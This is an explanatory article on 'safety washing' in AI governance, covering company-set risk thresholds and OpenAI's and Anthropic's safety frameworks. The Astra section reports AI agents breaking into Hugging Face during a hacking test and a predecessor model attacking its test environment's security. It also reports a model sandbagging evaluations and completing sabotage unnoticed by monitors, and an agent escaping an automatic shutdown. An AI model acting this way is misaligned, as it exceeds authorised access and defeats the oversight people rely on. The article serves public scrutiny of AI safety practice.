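# Safety washing in AI governance: company-set risk thresholds, the arms-race argument and weaker testing

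## What safety washing means, and who usually decides how much risk is acceptable

Safety washing is the practice of presenting a policy, test or label as a safeguard when it does little to reduce risk or does not bind the company that issued it. The term appears mainly in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where critics apply it to the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models might help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and some researchers fear that later models could escape human control. Each company publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. For the most part, the company also decides how much risk is acceptable.

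In aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, a regulator sets the limit and firms must meet it. Critics of the AI companies say that many frameworks reassure the public without restricting what the company does. Defenders reply that the developers understand their models better than any official does, and that nobody yet knows how to quantify the risk reliably.

### Where the term comes from

The term "safety washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which describes companies that mislead people into thinking a product or practice is good for the environment. The usual example is the hotel card that asks guests to reuse their towels to save the planet. Reusing towels also saved the hotels money on laundry, and Jay Westerveld, who coined "greenwashing", concluded that the real aim of such gestures was often profit. Animal-welfare advocates call similar practices "humanewashing", such as putting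 a picture of a rustic farm on a carton of eggs from an industrial shed.

Writers on two online forums applied the idea to AI. A post called *Safetywashing* appeared in 2022 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *Beware safety-washing*, a more detailed post published on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023, defined the practice as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a high priority for a company. For example, a company might choose a definition of safety that suits the research it already does, use the word to mean that its chatbots avoid offensive remarks, or hire a safety team and show it to journalists while giving it little power. The author thought some of this could be better than nothing, but also expected it to lead people to work for or invest in dangerous companies by mistake. A company that had already won public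 approval by calling its work safe would also have less reason to do the expensive work needed to justify that label.

That post appeared before the leading companies had published safety frameworks, so its examples are safety teams and talk about safety. Critics have since shifted the accusation to the frameworks, which contain promises that outsiders can compare with what the companies later did.

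### What an accuser has to show

A company is safety washing if all three of these conditions hold: it has led the public to believe that a safeguard binds it, the safeguard does not bind it or the company lowers it, and the company gains from the public's belief. A company that says plainly that it may change its thresholds at any time has a weak policy, but it is not safety washing, because it has not misled the public.

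Evidence for the public's belief is found more in announcements, interviews and testimony to legislators than in the fine print. It is harder to find out whether a safeguard binds, because observers learn very little when a company follows a rule that doesn't get in its way. They learn more when a test result would delay a launch or make a product worse. The company may gain customers, recruits, investors or a less strict law.

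A company can engage in safety washing without bad intent, though intent affects how much blame it deserves. *Beware safety-washing* cites a *Forbes* article on the related idea of "ethics washing", which divides offenders into those who act from ignorance, those whose good motives have weakened, those who stretch the truth and those who lie outright. The public ends up with the same false sense of security in every case. Leaving intent out of the definition is also practical, because outsiders can read a policy and watch a product launch but can seldom establish what the executives believed.

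Not every broken or altered promise is safety washing. Companies can have good reasons to revise a policy, since tests improve and a threat that looked serious may turn out to be minor. A revision is honest when the company announces it as a change, gives reasons that don't depend on its commercial interests, and stops taking credit for the old promise. Honesty is harder to judge when a company revises a rule that was about to hurt its business, because an honest company and a dishonest one might then publish much the same document.

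Safety washing differs from both faulty safeguards and regulatory capture. If a company relies on a filter it built to block questions about nerve agents, and a user finds a way round it, the filter is faulty. The company is safety washing only if it keeps advertising the filter after learning that it does not work. Regulatory capture is a fault in government, in which a public agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The public is then wrong about the regulator, whether or not it is also wrong about the company. Capture and safety washing can occur together, for instance if an agency adopts a company's own loose policy as the official standard.

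### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Judging whether a safeguard is strong enough requires knowing how much risk it should leave. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person will accept. A risk threshold turns that tolerance into a rule. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes it as the level above which someone must act and below which the risk may be left as it is.

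Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious person acquires a biological weapon using the model's instructions. A limit in that form would be a risk threshold. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, such as a rule that extra safeguards apply once a model can give a novice meaningful help in making such a weapon. A rule like this doesn't specify a probability of harm. Estimating that probability would require knowing how many people will try, how many of them the safeguards will stop and how often the rest will succeed.

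Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model raises a would-be attacker's chance of success from almost nothing to 1 in 100,000. If ten people a year try, the added risk of a successful attack is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If a thousand people try, it is about 1 in 100. The risk is a hundred times greater, even though the same model has crossed the same capability threshold. This calculation also leaves out how many deaths a successful attack would cause.

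Companies use capability thresholds because they can test a model's capabilities far more easily than they can estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues accept this but propose that companies start with the risk. A company would choose a risk threshold, trace how a model could lead to harm, work out the capability level at which the risk would pass the threshold, and use that level for everyday decisions. In 2024 they found that companies had been setting capability thresholds without basing them on a clear limit on risk. The closest they found to such a limit was Google's 2018 promise to proceed only where it believed that benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which they call a very vague threshold.

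The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous ability could therefore go undetected until after release.

### How other industries set the number

Older industries state their limits as probabilities. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

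The American engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors, proposed a similar pair of limits. *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (Starr, 1981) set the upper bound at about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, because people normally accept risks of about that size in daily life. It set a much lower target for designers, 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸). Engineers can only estimate the public risk from a reactor, by adding up the probabilities of many possible faults, so Starr deliberately left a gap between the target and the bound in case the estimate was wrong.

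Starr equates the target of 10⁻⁸ with 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but the correct figure is 0.01, and 0.1 would correspond to 10⁻⁷. Later writers have copied both figures. Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a RAND Corporation review, took the target to be 10⁻⁸, which is the safer reading. They also disliked the proposal because they thought a ten-thousandfold gap between the goal and the limit might cancel the benefit of having a number at all.

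Solomon and Nelson had gathered about 90 proposed safety criteria for nuclear power. The proposed limits on the yearly risk to a person living beside a reactor ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000. Very different numbers could have equally plausible reasons behind them, so technical knowledge alone had not settled the limit. Solomon and Nelson were firmer about what should happen once a limit existed. Some reactors then operating would have failed some of the proposed limits on core melts, and they advised redesigning those reactors to meet the standard where the cost was reasonable.

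The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, set its own number slowly and in public, according to its 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an advisory committee urged the commission to consider numerical goals and drafted a trial set the next year. In 1981 the commission held two workshops where industry, public interest groups and universities argued over the options. It published a draft for comment in 1982, revised it, tried the new version from 1983 and settled on a final policy in 1986. Under the 1983 version, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that an average person within a mile of the plant already faces from all other accidents. A matching goal covered deaths from cancer.

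Engineers also use a limit on overall risk to work out how reliable a particular safety device has to be, and they often express the answer as one of four Safety Integrity Levels. For example, if a tank would burst about once a year without protection, and society will tolerate at most one burst in 5,000 years, the pressure-relief system may fail no more than once in every 5,000 times it is needed. That requires level 3. The figures below come from Khlaaf and Myers West.

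| Safety Integrity Level | Chance that the device fails when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The example depends on the figure of 5,000 years, which no engineer can calculate. Starr held that experts should measure a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he and two colleagues wrote in a 1976 paper that the technologist's job in a democracy ends with the measurement, and that leaving the decision to experts is a sign of autocracy. The physicist Alvin Weinberg made a similar point about road traffic in an essay that Kunreuther (1982) reprinted in *Risk*. Americans believed that the speed limit of 55 miles an hour saved several thousand lives a year. A lower limit would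 have saved more, but the country had settled on 55 through politics. Weinberg thought that any standard of acceptable risk must include such a political choice, even when the risk is known exactly.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

AI has no equivalent of the NRC's 0.1%, only the safety frameworks. A typical framework lists the dangers the company will watch for, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. For each danger, it sets one or more capability thresholds, describes the tests that show whether a model has reached them, and lists the safeguards the company must have in place before going further. Some frameworks add a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models until the safeguards are ready. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most such efforts remained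 voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law. The tests sometimes change what a company does. In 2025, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Much of the present arrangement dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model, unless adequately reduced, "would be deemed intolerable". Each company could define its thresholds by the model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model, so it could keep the promise without stating a probability of harm. The governments at the summit said they also intended to identify thresholds, but the companies did not have to wait for those before setting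 their own.

There was a reasonable case for letting developers set their own risk thresholds. A developer has access to its model before outsiders do, knows how it trained the model, and can test it with the safeguards switched off. Governments had no reliable risk estimates on which to base a limit. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, but still advised against using thresholds as a strict rule for the time being. They worried, among other things, that a hard numerical limit would reward companies for producing low estimates.

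Nuclear history partly supports this case. According to the NRC, no method existed for calculating the safety of the standard American reactor until 1975. Officials licensed plants for years on cautious assumptions without directly answering how safe was safe enough. Even in 1983, the commission left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its safety goals because it said it had no basis for measuring those risks. The fear about AI and biological weapons also concerns deliberate misuse, so the lack of a number for that risk is less unusual than a comparison with aircraft parts would suggest.

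But in all those years without a number, a public body, not the company that built the reactor, judged whether it was safe enough to run. A developer's knowledge of its model is a good reason to let it do much of the measuring, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the limit. Starr argued that owners would often want more safety than the public demanded, because they wanted to protect an expensive plant. Yet Starr also wanted the regulator to set the rules for containment buildings and remote sites, since these protect the neighbours rather than the plant. Safeguards against the misuse of an AI model are more like the containment building, because if they fail, most of the harm falls on people who have no stake in the company.

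In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), specialists on AI policy generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds by themselves. They also agreed that outsiders should be able to verify the thresholds and that governments should be able to enforce them. The survey put 98 statements to experts in the autumn of 2024, and 166 of the 379 invited took part. They expected conflicts of interest, including companies underestimating a risk, knowingly or not, to stay below a threshold. Khlaaf and Myers West go further and argue that companies have taken over a decision that belongs to democratic institutions. However, the survey respondents also agreed that there were no reliable methods for estimating the risks, and they reached no consensus on how to justify a particular threshold.

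## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023 to the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published a trial version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. A second version followed in April 2025. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the framework's highest danger level for cybersecurity. It released the model 27 days later. The episode allows an unusually direct comparison between what a company said it would do at a threshold and what it did on reaching one.

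### The two versions compared

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each danger on a scale from Low to Critical. The company would score a model twice, before and after adding safeguards. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only the top two levels and dropped the second score. Both versions refer to "zero-day" attacks, which exploit a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about.

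| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| High in cybersecurity | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out such operations from a detailed plan | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice |
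| Critical in cybersecurity | Develops zero-day attacks of every severity across all software projects, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | The same, but with "many" well-defended critical systems in place of all software projects |
| Required at High | Safeguards that bring the risk down to Medium before release; tighter security | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release; tighter security |
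| Required at Critical | Safeguards that bring the risk down to High before further development, and to Medium before release | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard; safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the scores | Outside tests where OpenAI thinks them warranted |
| Final decision | The chief executive or a delegate; the board may reverse it | The same |

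OpenAI tightened some definitions and loosened others. The 2025 version makes Critical easier to reach in cybersecurity, because a model no longer has to threaten all software. The biology definitions became looser. In 2023, a model that let anyone make a known weapon was Critical, and one that let an expert devise a new threat was at least High. The 2025 version dropped both rules. High now means giving a novice meaningful help with known threats, and Critical means helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole process without human intervention.

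The bigger change is in how OpenAI judges its safeguards. In 2023 it planned to repeat its capability tests on the safeguarded model and see whether the score had fallen far enough. By 2025 it considered this method flawed. That view has some merit, because a model trained to refuse will do badly on a test of dangerous skills even if a patient attacker could get it to comply. OpenAI now lists the ways harm could occur, matches safeguards to each and tests how well those safeguards work.

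The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer specifies how much remaining risk is too much. In its announcement of the revision, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI advertised "stronger requirements" for what it means to minimize a risk sufficiently. A critical blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the standard "super vague" because the same words would suit any level of danger.

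Outside checks also became more optional. OpenAI replaced the promised audits with independent tests of a model's abilities, which it would arrange only if it thought a release warranted them, and only "when available and feasible". It gave yearly safety drills a lower priority, preferring continuous attempts to break its own safeguards. But the new version contained much more about the danger that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, and let employees request summaries of the test results.

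Decision-making power inside the company hardly changed between the two versions. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders, appointed by the chief executive or a delegate, reviews the tests and recommends what to do. The chief executive can reject its advice or decide without it, and both versions state that the group cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse decisions, and since 2025 its Safety and Security Committee has been responsible for overseeing them.

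### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as a risk alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model would be rated High if it could sway people as effectively as someone able to change a whole country's opinion. It would be rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, an ability OpenAI described as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. The 2025 version no longer tracks persuasion, as *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported in *Fortune* the day after its release.

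OpenAI said the framework now covered only severe harms, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. It thought many of the problems with persuasion needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would handle its own part through rules on how its models behave, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

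This reasoning works for the lower levels of the old scale, since a flood of competent opinion pieces may damage an election without killing anyone. It works badly for the top level, Critical. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could presumably talk some people into mass violence, and the blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quoted the old definition of Critical against OpenAI for that reason. OpenAI could have kept the Critical level and dropped the rest. OpenAI (2026) has since covered "harmful manipulation" in a separate document on compliance with American and European rules, published in May.

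### What the wording obliges OpenAI to do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined how much the second version commits the company to. They sorted its provisions by strength, from actions it merely allows, through those it encourages or requests, to demands, which nobody can work around. They found that it demands no risk evaluation. They classed testing as a request because the chief executive chooses the advisory group, sets the budget and may go ahead without the group's advice. They also compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that OpenAI had given priority to testing for only three of them.

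Their standard is severe. They stress that the framework is physically just a PDF file, but so is every corporate policy, including those that companies obey. They also hold that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with Medium capabilities because it deleted the Medium label. The 2023 version already explicitly permitted such releases, and OpenAI had released its o1 model with Medium ratings for both persuasion and biological and chemical risks. More importantly, o1's persuasion rating was one level below the point at which OpenAI would have had to add new safeguards before release. The 2025 revision therefore removed a limit that was close to applying, although this does not mean that any model was about to reach it.

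The finding about the chief executive is more solid because it comes directly from the framework's text. Coggins and colleagues weaken it slightly by adding that he helps lead the board committee that oversees him. They relied on the committee's original 2024 membership, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it in September of that year. They also studied only the framework's wording, which can show that OpenAI is free to ignore its advisers but not whether it would. A model reached the top of the framework's scale less than a year after they wrote.

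### What the framework required for Astra, and what OpenAI did

For a model at Critical in cybersecurity, the 2025 text required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Press accounts of a required halt were right, but the halt was to last only until OpenAI had written its own standard. It had not done so by April 2025. The framework's appendices give sample safeguards for High but none for Critical, a gap that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also pointed out. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical.

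In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened its research systems.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection against theft. It also extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools).

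The pause was partial. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements. A significant number of other jobs remained on hold, as did its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI said that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models did. It also wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, so sixteen days before the launch it had still not made the update that it had expected to make before any model reached Critical.

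The large training run for future versions of Astra restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical, and it declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI launched the model two days later.

The evidence for the rating was strong. In one trial, Astra built an attack that began when a well-protected browser opened a web page, then escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In another, it combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser, and during that test Astra found and used two more that were previously unknown. These results fit the 2025 definition, which refers to "many" well-defended systems, more easily than the older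 one, which referred to all software. On this point, the revision may have made OpenAI quicker to declare the danger.

OpenAI's protections had several layers. At launch, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with more defenders to follow. Monitors would watch the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looked unauthorized. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one in 12 for the other layers to catch. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the security systems around them. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, to caution that a lack of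 failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

In August, OpenAI had named monitoring as one of three safeguards on which its approach rested. On launch day, it acknowledged in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that this happened largely under instruction and that Astra was otherwise less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

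OpenAI had promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and AI safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. *Path to Astra* mentions outside attempts to break the safeguards, but it names no independent body that had confirmed the rating or agreed that the remaining risk was low enough. The system card describes a joint test with Gray Swan, a security company, of Astra's resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. Prompt injection endangers users, but it is a different risk from a criminal asking the model for help with an attack.

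The 2025 framework did not make the release depend on an outsider's approval. The 2023 version came closer, with a hypothetical case very like Astra's. In it, OpenAI forecasts a Critical cyber risk six months ahead and stops training the model until safeguards are in place. If OpenAI can find qualified auditors, an outside audit confirms that the safeguards work before development enters the dangerous range.

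### Whether the threshold bound the company

OpenAI's defenders can cite substantial evidence. The company published an alarming finding about its own product within a day of reaching it. It accepted delays and a large computing bill, and it restricted the abilities that had caused the alarm. The framework did not forbid the release of a Critical model with adequate safeguards, so a launch in September was not in itself a breach. OpenAI also did not invoke its competitor clause in its announcements, though the clause might have let it weaken its safeguards in response to a rival.

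It is less clear how much of this the threshold caused. The two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and might have happened without the framework. OpenAI says the finding about Astra led to a second round of measures, including a pause on work that fell short of the new controls and monitoring of all the model's tool use. These measures are better evidence that the threshold had an effect.

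Critics object that OpenAI defined the danger, designed the controls, judged them good enough and released the product within a month. The framework called for a halt, but OpenAI continued developing Astra wherever it considered the controls adequate. The company could reply that it did not confirm the Critical rating until 1 September. But it had written in 2025 that even a model forecast to reach Critical needed extra safeguards during development, and it already had serious evidence by 7 August.

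A better reply is that the new security requirements were the missing Critical standard, so work that met them could properly continue. *Path to Astra* sets two aims for such a model: to stop malicious users from carrying out serious attacks with it, and to detect and contain harmful actions it takes by itself. But neither aim comes with a stated failure rate or test result that would have kept Astra off the market, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the standard or wrote it to fit the safeguards it already had.

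On this evidence, the threshold changed how OpenAI developed Astra and probably when the company released it, but gave nobody outside the company a way to stop the launch. OpenAI published the rating and the remaining weaknesses, which counts against a charge of safety washing. The charge is strongest on the word "halt", which the public would take to mean that development stops.

### David Robinson's resignation

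About a month after the launch, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to the *Indian Express* article "OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'". He explained his reasons in an essay for *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

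Robinson blamed OpenAI's mindset rather than a missing rule, as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) notes. In passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he describes a company that rushes from one launch to the next and starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields. He also wanted new science to ensure that much more capable models would make safe choices when no one is watching, and he wanted it before anyone built them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also cited the Hugging Face break-in and a later case in which an automatic shutdown failed to stop a rogue agent. He thought AI companies worked with far less redundancy than the nuclear and aviation industries,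 where engineers try to ensure that no single fault can cause a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

The pauses of that summer partly support the reply. But Robinson objected to safeguards that arrive after the problem, and OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in fits his description. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards already protecting its public products would have prevented the break-in. Yet it had not monitored all the training and testing in which its models used tools, and it made such monitoring compulsory for its most capable models only after the break-in.

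## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its commitment to pause

OpenAI's framework called for a halt at the highest danger level but let OpenAI decide when the halt could end. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, made a promise that sounded firmer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 as the first safety framework from any AI company, committed it not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. In November, days before its initial public offering, it told investors it had met a threshold that could have forced it to stop under the old policy.

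### The promise and its early revisions

The first version of the policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each specifying the safeguards required for models of a given ability. If Anthropic could not put the next level's safeguards in place before a model reached that level, it would pause development and release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, quotes Anthropic's description of the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

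Outsiders took the commitment to pause at face value. In 2024, TIME's *Inside Anthropic* described a company that had "voluntarily constrained itself", and reported that chief executive Dario Amodei hoped competitors would make similar pledges and governments would eventually pass binding rules. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it could no longer control them. The commitment was weaker than this in the small print, which always contained a competitor clause. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

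Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records most of the changes below.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with the commitment to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; makes the rules on testing and safeguards less specific |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
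| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; moves stronger safeguards into recommendations for the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; notes that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, request outside reviews |
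| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; lets Anthropic show complete risk reports to fewer staff |

The 2024 revision followed a review of the policy's first year. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and, in others, had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the lapses harmless and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required a general argument that a model was well short of each threshold. The change had a technical reason, since tests go out of date quickly, but it also made it harder for outsiders to check whether Anthropic had followed its own rules.

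Version 2.2 changed a single footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working secretly for a foreign government, from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the standard. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick for getting round its filters than from theft. It added that few employees would be able to steal a model. This is plausible, although a thief who published the model would give it to many people at once. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first had to meet it.

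The best evidence that the policy changed Anthropic's behavior also comes from that month, when the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its model posed little risk of helping novices make biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its own, says the company's filters against requests for this kind of help are strong because the policy led researchers to prioritize them and required busy departments to cooperate. Karnofsky is not neutral, but his account is specific, and the filters had a commercial cost because they sometimes blocked legitimate customers.

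### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the existing ASL-3 safeguards in its own plans. Security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, which the old policy had set as a future requirement, became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it calls "not hard commitments".

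In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes AI safety as a collective-action problem, one that no developer can solve alone. It argues that the danger to society comes from all AI developers together, so a company that makes its own models safe removes only part of it. If that company paused to build better safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or use its position for the public good, and the world might be less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic therefore promises unconditionally only what it expects to achieve alone, and says it will press for the rest by example and through public policy. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

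Whether a pause by one company makes the world less safe depends on how its rivals react. If four developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a fifth, more careful one has a 0.5% chance, the total risk is about 4.5%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4%. Stopping increases the total only if it raises the rivals' average risk above about 1.125%, an increase of one-eighth. That could happen if the rivals hired the careful company's researchers for other work, or felt less pressure to improve their safeguards. Stopping could also lower the rivals' risk if competition from the careful company had been making them hurry. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of either effect.

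Any developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that his colleagues there understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly (Fortune, 2026).

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it on broader grounds. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core aim of these policies, and wished the first version had not so strongly implied a promise to pause. The aims were to make companies build safeguards faster, to try out rules that governments might adopt and to spread knowledge of the risks. In his view, targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as the biological filters turned out to be. He did not think this was true of protection against theft by the best-funded governments.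 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the level requiring such protection within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build it by then except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Karnofsky also doubted that a lone pause would persuade anyone. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a company that stopped and raised the alarm to look deluded, while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from mutual restraint but each does better by not holding back, because he thought some of Anthropic's competitors would see its pause simply as an opportunity. He accepted that pausing alone might be right in future, but had little confidence that he could define the circumstances well enough to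 commit to it. That is a fair objection to a rigid rule, but without a commitment the public cannot tell in advance what would make Anthropic stop.

### GovAI's mixed assessment

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They approved of the Risk Reports, which cover some unreleased models and must explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead. They also valued Anthropic's promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard where the cost is comparable. They had always thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep.

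Williams and Freund worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without the required safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They did not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic called the risk too high and justified the release anyway. They also noted that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals did not match them, but now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Other companies might copy the weaker commitments without adopting the new reports. Williams and Freund also argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

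One justification Anthropic gave for the rewrite was that crossing a high threshold under the old policy would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Koessler and colleagues had a similar worry about numerical limits on risk. Anthropic responded by reducing the consequences of crossing a threshold. It could instead have kept the consequences and let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed, but version 3.0 leaves that decision with Anthropic. The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model past the AI research threshold and omits information that an outsider would need to judge it.

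### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic added this threshold in 2024 because AI that speeds up AI development could bring on other dangers before anyone was ready. In March 2025 it created two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

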